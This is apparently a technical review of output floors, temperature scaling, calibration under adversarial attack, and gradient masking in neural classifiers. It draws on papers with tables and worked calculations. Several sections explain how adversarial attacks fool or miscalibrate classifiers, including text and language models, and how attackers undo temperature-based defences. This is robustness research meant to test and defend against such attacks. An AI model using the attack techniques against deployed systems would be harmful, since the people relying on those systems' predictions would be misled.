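Setting ε after training, on labelled examples the network has not seen, avoids the problem of memorised labels. The calculation is also easy because, with the network fixed, each mixed probability is linear in ε, so its logarithm is concave. The held-out log likelihood therefore has a single peak, whereas learning ε and the weights together is not a convex problem.

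People more often use held-out data to fit a temperature. An invented example with ten classes and 100 held-out images shows the difference. The network gets 90 images right, each time giving the true class probability 0.99 and splitting the rest equally among the other classes. It gets the other ten wrong, giving probability 0.00001 to the true class and to each of the other classes it didn't pick. The last column shows the loss on a later mistake in which the top logit is 40 higher than the true class's logit.

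| Output | Best setting | Held-out log loss | Loss on the later mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 1.16 | 40 |
| Softmax with temperature | T = 1.85 | 0.81 | 21.6 |
| Uniform mixing | ε = 0.11 | 0.55 | 4.5 |

A temperature rescales the loss on the later mistake but leaves it unbounded. It can reduce the loss on the ten bad mistakes only by also flattening the 90 good predictions. Mixing does well here because the mistakes are extreme and the logits don't distinguish them from the good predictions. If the network's only fault were that all its logits were twice too large, T = 2 would correct every probability exactly, and no value of ε could. One can also use both, applying the temperature first and then mixing.

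### A temperature from the size of the network

Some recent work tries to do without any search. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, set the temperature used during training from M, the number of features that feed the output layer. Each logit is a sum of M terms, so its spread can grow with M and sharpen the softmax. Their formula counteracts this:

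T = 0.7239·√M − 4.706,

with T kept between 1 and 512. They also add a batch normalisation layer, which standardises the features, just before the output layer. For the 2,048 features of ResNet50, a common image network, the formula gives T = 28.

The experiments don't support the abstract's claim that the number of features uniquely determines the best temperature. When Hasegawa and Sakai fitted the formula separately to nine combinations of network and dataset, the coefficient of √M ranged from 0.84 to 7.09, even with the extra layer. They then added corrections for the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. The table gives average test accuracy over eight image datasets not used to fit the formulas.

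| Network | T = 1 | Formula | Formula with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained from scratch | 63.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.9% |
| Swin Transformer, pretrained | 85.0% | 81.0% | 87.3% |

The basic formula helped a lot when training started from scratch but made the pretrained networks worse. With both corrections, the averages improved in all three cases, although one network in another test dropped to 5% accuracy until Hasegawa and Sakai changed its learning rate. This sensitivity is expected, because at the same output probabilities a temperature of 28 makes the gradients on the logits 28 times smaller. Part of the effect may therefore be the same as lowering the learning rate.

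They measured only accuracy, not log loss, calibration or resistance to attack. The rule also provides no probability floor. A network trained at T = 28 can recover any level of confidence by making its logits 28 times larger, although the usual penalty on large weights discourages this.

### A floor relative to another model

A floor need not be the same for every class and input. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, consider a network that is already in use and an update that might improve it. They require the updated output to give every class at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the old network gave it:

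new probability ≥ e^(−H) × old probability.

With H = 1, their main setting, the fraction is 37%. Taking logarithms shows that the new log loss can exceed the old one by at most H, whichever class is correct. This limits only the added loss, so the total can still be large. If the old network gave the correct class a probability of one in a million, its loss was 13.8 and the new loss may be as high as 14.8.

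Every output that meets this condition is a mixture that puts weight e^(−H) on the old network's output and the rest on any distribution. Uniform mixing is the special case in which the old network guesses uniformly and e^(−H) = ε. For ten classes and ε = 0.01, the uniform guess has a loss of 2.3 and H is 4.6, which add up to the familiar ceiling of 6.9.

A relative floor allows predictions to change. For example, an old output of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes could become 0.22 and 0.78. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez therefore set a second, much tighter limit on the average worst-case damage over a batch of predictions, and use the old network if they cannot verify both limits.

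The main test used ogbn-arxiv, a network of research papers linked by citations, in batches of 4,096 papers. The old network's temperature came from held-out labels for 2018, a year later than its training labels. Over 2,048 batches, the method lowered the average log loss by 0.0065, compared with 0.0039 for applying the update in full. The loss rose by more than 0.002 in 12 batches with the method and in 159 with the full update. A simpler correction of the final output, under the same limits, lowered the average loss by 0.0056, with 14 batches rising by more than 0.002, so most of the benefit does not depend on the more complex mechanism inside the network. The limit on each prediction reduced the gain by only about 3%.

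Here the operator sets the size of the floor by deciding how much damage to accept. H is chosen without using any data, and the guarantee holds even if the update is faulty. It does not cover an attacker who alters the input to both networks.

### Floors in proofs about language models

Language models are classifiers too: at each step they assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of size V. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, needed a floor for a mathematical reason. They wanted to prove that a model's loss on new documents cannot be much higher than its loss on training documents. The standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

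expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Here m is the number of training documents and P(h) is a prior probability, which is higher for models that compress to fewer bits. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. Ordinary log loss has no maximum, so Δ is infinite and the bound is useless.

Lotfi and colleagues used uniform mixing, which they call prediction smoothing, to replace each probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V. A larger α narrows the range of the loss but makes the model fit the text less well. They can choose α separately for each model after training, so it doesn't affect what the model learns. The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original.

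Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, solved for the weight with algebra. Their bound charges C times the loss ceiling, where C is roughly the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. Smoothing adds at most −log(1 − α) to the loss on any token, so the quantity to keep small is

−log(1 − α) + C·log(V/α).

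Setting the derivative to zero gives α = C/(1 + C), which matches the approximate value they state. In their typical case, C is about 1/9 and V is 50,000, so α comes out at 0.1.

| α | Most that smoothing adds to the loss | C × ceiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

If α modelled wrong labels, α = 0.1 would mean that a tenth of all tokens are random draws from the vocabulary, which is implausible for ordinary text. The value is high because the proof has to allow for the worst case on every token. Even so, the guarantee is loose. Finzi and colleagues estimate that it allows the expected loss to be about 1.8 per token higher than the training loss, which is around 2.

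*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) introduces a new way to optimise the weight α, which gives tighter bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) returns to a fixed α.

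## Calibration when classes overlap

A fixed β of 0.001 does little harm when every input clearly belongs to one class. When classes overlap, inputs that look alike can have different labels. If the best possible classifier is right six times out of ten on some kind of input, its confidence there should be 0.6, but the robustmax tends to give 0.999.

### Four output rules on the same data

The most direct comparison comes from Galy-Fajou, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate*. They generated seven artificial datasets, each with 500 points in three classes. The points of each class formed a Gaussian cloud, whose variance ranged from 0, where the classes are sharply separated, to 1, where they are almost indistinguishable. On each dataset they fitted Gaussian process classifiers with four output rules: the softmax, the robustmax, the all-or-nothing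 rule without a floor, and a rule of their own called the logistic-softmax. With f_k for the score of class k, the logistic-softmax is

p_k = σ(f_k) / (σ(f₁) + … + σ(f_K)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

They designed it to make fitting faster. It has no floor, because σ approaches zero for very negative scores.

All four rules performed similarly on well-separated classes. As the overlap grew, robustmax's log loss and ECE became much worse than those of the others. At a variance of 0.5, its probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1, even where the classes overlapped. The other three rules gave intermediate probabilities there and were about equally well calibrated.

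In the extreme case where three classes are completely indistinguishable, any classifier would be right a third of the time. With no uncertainty about which score was highest, a robustmax with β = 0.001 would have an ECE of 0.67 and an average log loss of 5.1. Predicting a probability of one third for each class would give an ECE of 0 and a log loss of 1.1.

Galy-Fajou and colleagues then tested three of the rules, leaving out the softmax, on five larger datasets of 58,000 to 581,000 points. Error rates were similar. The robustmax had a worse log loss than the logistic-softmax on every dataset except MNIST, where it was slightly better, which they attributed to the digits being easy to separate. The all-or-nothing rule without a floor had a slightly better log loss than the logistic-softmax on most of the datasets but took 10 to 100 times as long to train. They used GPflow for the robustmax,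 where β is 0.001 by default.

*Scalable Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification using Expectation Propagation* (Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) had already reported the same pattern on smaller datasets. The table shows average test log loss over 20 repetitions, with the loss of a uniform guess for comparison.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | All-or-nothing rule, no floor | Robustmax, fixed floor |
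|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 1.79 | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| Svmguide2 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Waveform | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Vehicle | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Satellite | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Vowel | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| New Thyroid | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Wine | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The robustmax did about as well as the rule without a floor on the three easiest datasets and worse on the rest. On Glass, where the 2011 robust classifier had a clear lead in balanced accuracy, the robustmax did worse than guessing. A rule of this kind can therefore pick the right class relatively often and still give very poor probabilities. (The 2011 classifier also learnt its ε.) On MNIST the two rules were again close, with log losses of 0.073 without a floor and 0.069 for the robustmax.

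The largest test used about two million US flights. The classifiers had to label each flight as on time, late or early from facts such as the aircraft's age and departure time, which leave a lot of doubt about any single flight. The classifiers had similar error rates, but the robustmax's log loss started to rise partway through training.

### Why certainty pays

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 60% of the time and to class 2 40% of the time, and that a classifier gives class 1 the probability q. Its average log loss is

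−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Now suppose the loss is linear, equal to 1 minus the probability of the correct class. The average becomes

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q,

which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

| Probability given to class 1 | Average log loss | Average linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.40 |

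The usual training objective for the robustmax is linear in P, the probability that the labelled class has the highest score. Training therefore pushes P towards 1 for the majority class, even where classes overlap. The classifier then gives that class a probability of 0.999, and its log loss on new data with the same overlap is 2.76, compared with 0.67 for calibrated probabilities.

The penalty for moving away from the prior counteracts this only weakly. Suppose ten training examples share the same input, six from class 1 and four from class 2, and the two class scores are independent and start with mean 0 and variance 1. With β = 0.001, raising the classifier's confidence that class 1 has the higher score from 50% to 99% adds 0.9 to the penalty and lowers the loss by 6.8, so the classifier becomes almost certain even though four of the ten labels are class 2.

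Exact Bayesian inference would be even more extreme. Each label multiplies the odds by 999 in favour of its own class, so a majority of two gives odds of 999², or about a million to one. The model assumes that a label disagrees with the top score by accident only one time in a thousand, which makes four accidents far more probable than six. The overconfidence therefore comes partly from the assumption behind β, and a better approximation would not remove it.

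### Why the rule without a floor stayed calibrated

Without a floor, the all-or-nothing rule can still give correct probabilities where classes overlap if the scores include noise. The rule gives zero probability to any label that disagrees with the top score, so the scores have to account for every label. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato's scores included separate random noise for each example, which turns the hard boundary into the soft one of the probit. If class 1 wins the noisy comparison 60% of the time, averaging over the noise gives the correct probability of 0.6.

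But this explanation depends on how Galy-Fajou and colleagues fitted the rule. They write that they fitted all four rules in the artificial test by variational inference, the method behind the linear objective, with gradients estimated by sampling. They can't have done exactly that for the rule without a floor, because variational inference averages the log probability over the uncertain scores. Under a Gaussian, there is always some chance that a wrong class has the highest score. The log probability is then minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato had already pointed out that this prevents variational inference from using the rule. Galy-Fajou and colleagues must have changed something, such as adding a very small floor or using a different objective. For the larger datasets, they used Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato's expectation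 propagation.

Expectation propagation comes closer to averaging the probability before taking the logarithm. With noisy scores, that order gives the log loss in the table above, which is lowest at 0.6. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato attribute the robustmax's poor log loss to the variational order, not to the floor. Their comparison can't show which is responsible, because the two classifiers differed in both the floor and the fitting method.

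The variational order can't be the whole explanation either, because Galy-Fajou and colleagues fitted both the softmax and the logistic-softmax variationally, and both stayed calibrated. With either rule, the log loss on a label keeps growing as the scores move further against it, so the average loss still penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Further evidence comes from *Scalable Gaussian Process Classification with Additive Noise for Various Likelihoods* (Liu, Ong and colleagues, 2019), which kept the floor and the variational objective and added different amounts of Gaussian noise to the scores. The noise made almost no difference. On datasets with more than two classes, the average log loss was 0.237 without noise and 0.233 and 0.235 with it. The objective is linear in P in all three cases. A softmax classifier had a lower log loss, 0.186, but slightly lower accuracy, at 92.6% against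 93.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the softmax's lower log loss to the shape of the noise it implies, but another possible cause is its objective, which isn't linear in P.

They also compared a fixed floor with a learned one. On Adult, a two-class dataset, the log loss rose during training when the parameter was fixed at 0.001. Learning the parameter improved the loss markedly. They argue that with a fixed floor, training raises the objective by distorting the means and variances of the model's scores. For two classes, they derived the best value of the parameter, which matches the formula β = 1 − P̄ from the previous section.

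In the calibrated classifiers, the loss on a label keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in a different class. In the robustmax, that loss stops at a ceiling, so training can accept errors on the minority labels and lower the total loss by making the classifier certain of the majority class. That would remove the pressure to be uncertain. This is an inference, and a clean test would require removing the floor and changing nothing else, which variational inference doesn't allow.

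### The floor without the all-or-nothing rule

A floor does not by itself cause miscalibration if the true probabilities lie within the range the classifier can give. A softmax with uniform mixing can give any probability between ε/K and 1 − ε + ε/K, and training applies the log loss directly to that probability. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier gives exactly the true probabilities, even though the loss on a confident mistake is capped.

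The next table separates the two ingredients, using an invented two-class problem in which half the inputs always belong to one class and the other half are split 60/40 between the two. The robustmax rows assume the classifier is certain which score is highest.

| Output | Confidence, clear inputs | Confidence, 60/40 inputs | ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.337 |
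| Softmax with mixing, ε = 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.337 |
| Robustmax, β = 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.199 | 1.382 |
| Robustmax, β learnt (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 |

The second and third rows have the same floor, 0.001. Uniform mixing barely increases the log loss, while the robustmax quadruples it because it gives the top class the same probability for both kinds of input.

In the last row, learning β gives a confidence of 0.8, which is right on average, so the ECE is zero. But 0.8 is too low for half the inputs and too high for the rest, which shows up only in the log loss. A real Gaussian process restores some of the difference between inputs, because its scores are less certain for some than for others. That helps to explain why the hybrid with a learnt β had a better log loss than the ordinary softmax network in the CIFAR-10 test by Bradshaw and colleagues. This test is the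 strongest evidence that the robustmax can beat a softmax on difficult data. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest, however, that the robustmax usually does worse when both use the same kind of Gaussian process, even with a learnt floor.

Uniform mixing harms calibration when the true probabilities lie outside the range it allows. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, confidence cannot exceed 0.991, so a classifier that could be right 99.99% of the time is underconfident by about 0.009. The weight of 0.1 used in the proofs about language models has a larger effect, limiting confidence to about 0.9 even on words that the model could have predicted with certainty.

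Newer Gaussian process classifiers can make the choice between these output rules unnecessary. Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026) convert class probabilities into unrestricted numbers and fit those by regression in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*. They report that the resulting probabilities are reliable.

### What calibration means on attacked inputs

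Calibration is a property of a classifier on a whole population of inputs. An attacker chooses the inputs, so the population depends on the attack. On the images where an attack has succeeded, accuracy is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. Confidence can't fall below 1/K for K classes, so no classifier can be calibrated on these images. With ten classes, the lowest possible ECE is 0.1, for a classifier that gives every class the same probability.

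The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on where the attack stops. Successful Carlini–Wagner attacks stop just past the decision boundary. On MNIST images from these attacks, Bradshaw and colleagues measured an average log loss of 0.83 for the hybrid and 0.72 for the small ordinary network. These losses imply that the average probability of the true class was at least 0.44 for the hybrid and 0.49 for the ordinary network. The hybrid's ECE on these images is therefore between 0.44 and 0.56, and the ordinary network's is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the hybrid has no clear advantage. The losses are too far below the ceiling of 9.1 for it to have any effect. An attack that continued further into the wrong class's region could raise the hybrid's ECE to 0.999.

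An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing any of its predictions. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tests four such attacks on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The table gives ECE, computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, for attacks of size 2/255.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
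|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Lower the true class's probability | 0.472 | 0.116 |
| Raise the true class's probability | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| Lower the predicted class's probability | 0.252 | 0.135 |
| Raise the predicted class's probability | 0.237 | 0.009 |

Lowering the true class's probability does the most damage to the standard network's calibration because it makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't reveal the damage. Adversarial training reduces the damage, but the network has a worse ECE before any attack.

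Two of the attacks lowered the ECE of one or both networks. The adversarially trained network's ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.009 when the attack made it more confident in whatever it predicted, presumably because it had been underconfident. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which attacks that lower a language model's stated confidence can appear to reduce its ECE because the model was already overconfident. A low ECE under a single attack is therefore weak evidence of reliable confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) defines four forms of attack that aim directly to cause miscalibration.

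A floor offers little protection against attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its label. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, such an attack can still move the confidence anywhere from just above 0.1 to 0.991, if the network's logits allow it. A robustmax with fixed scores is immune because its confidence is always 1 − β, but a constant confidence can't show which predictions to trust. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a similar conflict in models that answer questions about images. The attack changed the confidence without changing any answers, and none of the tested ways of measuring confidence stayed both informative and robust. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends label-preserving attacks to neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

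Good calibration on clean inputs does not carry over to attacks that change the model's answers. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models on pages with injected misleading content. Expected calibration error under attack ranged from 0.07 to 0.53 across eight combinations of model and attack, and exceeded 0.38 in six of them. Under one attack, accuracy was 37% while average confidence was 76%. Adversarial training against ordinary attacks doesn't reliably fix this, since *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that attacks aimed at entropy exposed weak calibration in an adversarially trained model.

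### Guarantees for confidence

Emde and colleagues also tried to bound the damage that any attack of a given size could do. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. For each input, the method can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within some distance of that input, and that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

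These limits give a worst case for the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. The attacker does best by pushing correct predictions down to l and wrong ones up to u. If nine predictions are correct with l = 0.7 and one is wrong with u = 0.8, the worst score is

(9 × 0.3² + 0.8²) / 10 = 0.145.

The worst ECE is harder to find because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, so their figure is approximate and may be too low.

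On CIFAR-10, for input changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5, the estimated worst-case ECE was 0.49 after ordinary adversarial training. Fine-tuning on inputs chosen to damage calibration lowered it to 0.41, with similar guaranteed accuracy. For sizes up to 1.0, it fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lowered it by only one or two percentage points. The errors remained large after fine-tuning, though they describe the worst case, not a typical attack.

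*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin without retraining the classifier. The bound is the sum of the error on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and L × R, where R is the size of the attack and L is the steepest slope of the confidence among the examples in the bin. On eight medical image datasets, the measured error under attack stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. On three others, whose test images differed from the images used to compute the bound, the share fell to between 23% and 57% for one network.

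The weak point is the estimate of L, which Fillioux and colleagues take from the gradient at the unaltered image, although the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. A robustmax, or a softmax that gives one class almost all the probability, has a nearly flat output at that image. The estimate of L would then be close to zero and the limit would look tight, even if the confidence drops sharply nearer the boundary.

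## Temperature and apparent robustness

A nearly flat output can also make an attack fail, even without a probability floor. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a trained text classifier, and its accuracy under one attack almost tripled.

### One classifier at three temperatures

The classifier was DeBERTa, a language model trained here to label film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. Raina and colleagues ran it at its normal temperature, a very low one and a very high one. The low temperature raised its average confidence on unaltered reviews from 97.08% to 99.98%, and the high one reduced it to 50.00007%. They then tried four attacks that make small changes to a review. DeepWordBug changes characters and the other three replace words. The table shows accuracy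 in per cent.

| Attack | Normal temperature | Very low (overconfident) | Very high (underconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.96 | 88.96 | 88.96 |
| BAE | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.21 |
| TextFooler | 17.82 | 54.35 | 20.98 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 59.29 | 25.17 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 65.60 | 32.18 |

None of these gains can be real, because changing the temperature never changes the predicted class. The overconfident version misclassifies every altered review that the normal version misclassifies. The gains appeared only because the attacks stopped finding such reviews.

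The effect was even larger on AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. There the low temperature raised accuracy under PWWS from 42% to 88%, close to the classifier's 94% without an attack.

### Why the search fails

PWWS and TextFooler rank the words in a review by how much each one affects the classifier's output, and use the ranking to decide which words to replace. Suppose the correct label's logit is 4 higher than the other label's. Removing an important word would reduce the difference to 2, and removing an unimportant one would reduce it to 3.9. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the correct label is 0.982 for the full review, 0.881 without the important word and 0.980 without the unimportant one, so the important word clearly ranks higher.

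At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40, 20 and 39. All three probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Both words therefore appear to have no effect, and the attack has no basis for choosing between them.

Raina and colleagues checked this by comparing the word rankings for the normal and overconfident versions at the first step of each attack. The rank correlation averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They attribute the failure to the confidence's narrow range, which gives the attack a noisy signal. Rounding probably causes much of that noise. With two classes, a lower temperature changes the sizes of the drops in probability but not their order, so exact arithmetic would preserve a ranking based on the drops.

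Rounding can also explain the high-temperature results. A confidence of 50.00007% is only about twelve 32-bit floating-point steps above one half, so the effects of all the words can take only roughly a dozen values.

These two attacks estimate a word's influence by changing the input and observing the output, without computing the network's gradient. So even an attack that doesn't use gradients can fail against a saturated output.

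### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker can undo the change of temperature. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a new temperature, searched for adversarial reviews on this rescaled copy of the classifier, and tested those reviews on the deployed classifier.

They chose the new temperature in two ways. The first was ordinary calibration, which minimises log loss on labelled held-out reviews. The second was to search for the temperature at which an attack succeeds most often. Accuracy under attack is high at very low and very high temperatures and lower in between, so a one-dimensional search can find the minimum. The next table gives percentage accuracy under PWWS.

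| Classifier | As served | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.42 | 20.46 | – |
| Overconfident | 59.29 | 20.45 | 20.90 |
| Underconfident | 25.17 | 27.58 | 20.86 |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.07 | 23.08 | 22.16 |
| PGD adversarial training, normalised gradients | 64.45 | 25.20 | – |
| PGD adversarial training, ordinary gradients | 26.70 | 26.74 | – |

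For the overconfident classifier, either method reduced the gain from 38.9 points to less than half a point.

Calibration did not work on the underconfident classifier. Its average confidence afterwards was still 50.00004%, so the optimiser had not found a useful temperature. Anyone who recalibrates a model should therefore check that its confidence has changed. Platt scaling, a more flexible correction, was worse. It left accuracy under PWWS at 37% for the overconfident classifier, with large variation between runs, and raised it to 73% for the underconfident one.

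The last three rows concern unintended overconfidence. DDi (Danskin's Descent Direction) is an adversarial training method that rescales every gradient to a fixed length before updating the weights. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to this rescaling, which also caused overconfidence in ordinary training. Before recalibration, DDi appeared to gain about 40 points, but its real gain was two or three. PGD training with ordinary gradients gained about six points and kept that gain after recalibration.

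### Defensive distillation and obfuscated gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network with a high softmax temperature and recording the probabilities it gives to the training images. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at a temperature of 1 when used. On one network, this defensive distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to a reduction in gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

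Those tiny gradients come from resetting the temperature to 1 after training. A network trained at temperature T produces logits about T times larger, to compensate for their being divided by T. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At temperature 1, logits this large are no longer scaled down, so they saturate the softmax, and most of the gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

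In the original tests of distillation, a standard attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified the attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack turned 96.4% of digit images into a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The attacks in their longer study succeeded on every image. With a better attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example it found.

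Some old attacks were harder to repair. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Another attack failed even though it used the logits directly, because it gave changes in irrelevant logits as much weight as changes in leading ones. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up that proposes a revised method, acknowledges that attacks can evade the original and also points to adversarial examples that transfer from other models.

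Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The causes included numerical instability, random noise and very deep computations. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

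Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

### A saturating activation from 2022

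In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) set out to mask gradients. They passed each logit through a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent (tanh) before the softmax. During training they divided the logit by a temperature of 20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, then removed the division when using the trained model.

The slope of a sigmoid at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). If training at a temperature of 20 brings the divided logit to 5, the logit itself is 100. When the division is removed after training, the slope is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for an attack to use. The wrong classes saturate at the other end of the curve, so targeted attacks also lose the gradient they still had against defensive distillation.

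The inputs to the softmax now lie between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for tanh. With ten classes, this limits confidence to 0.232 or 0.450 and gives every class a floor probability.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 6/255, an iterated version of FGSM fooled the ordinary network 96.8% of the time and the sigmoid network 3.1% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled them 100% and 3.1% of the time, respectively.

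Two of the five warning signs appear in these results. One-step FGSM succeeded more often than its iterated version against the sigmoid network, at 4.0% compared with 3.1%. Doubling the allowed change from 3/255 to 6/255 had almost no effect on success rates. FGSM's rate went from 4.07% to 4.04%, and Carlini–Wagner's went from 2.9% to 3.1%.

Tuna and colleagues did not report any transferred or gradient-free attacks, although in their review of earlier work they describe the gradient-free Square Attack as able to break masked gradients. They could have run an even simpler test by removing the activation, attacking the raw logits and using the resulting images against the full network. Sigmoid and tanh preserve order, so the networks with and without the activation always predict the same class, apart from ties caused by rounding. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally works well on raw logits,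 so its near-total failure suggests it was using the saturated values instead.

### A high training temperature in 2025

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) kept the ordinary softmax and changed only the temperature during training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for their ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

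| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

The paper runs its attacks at a temperature of 1 and argues that this leaves the attacker's gradients at full strength. Defensive distillation suggests the opposite, because training at a temperature of 100 and then attacking at 1 made its gradients vanish.

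The table rules out a robust accuracy of 94%. Both attacks had the same size limit, and at a training temperature of 100 the Carlini–Wagner attack left only 37.32% of the images correctly classified. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, and it may be much lower, because this version of the attack was weak even against the ordinary network, where it left 19% of the images correctly classified and PGD left none.

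Xuan and colleagues state that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also exclude two stronger attacks, one of which is insensitive to logit scale, arguing that they aim at one wrong class at a time and so are not truly untargeted. This distinction does not matter for robust accuracy. If an attack makes the network classify a cat as a dog, that is an error whether or not the attack was aiming for "dog".

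They also combined a high temperature with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 49.2%. This result is more plausible, since the temperature applied only to the clean images in the training loss. But the gain may instead arise because a high temperature shrinks the gradients from the clean images, so the network learns relatively more from the attacked ones. They reported only PGD results for these adversarially trained networks.

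| | Tuna and colleagues | Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Sigmoid or tanh, then softmax | Softmax |
| Training temperature | 20 or 50 | Up to 100 |
| Temperature in use | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks | FGSM, iterated FGSM, targeted versions of both, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool | PGD, Carlini–Wagner |
| Insensitive to logit scale? | Only DeepFool, and not to saturation | No |

DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image and estimates the distance to a decision boundary by dividing a gap between scores by the slope of that gap. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the gap and the slope by ten, so the estimate stays the same. A sigmoid flattens some scores much more than others, and DeepFool does not correct for this.

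### A gain that survived recalibration

Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa at a high temperature but recalibrated the network before attacking it. The table gives percentage accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes after recalibration. Both versions used normalised gradients.

| Attack | Trained at T = 1 | Trained at T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 | 87.55 |
| BAE | 32.40 | 35.83 |
| TextFooler | 18.79 | 26.83 |
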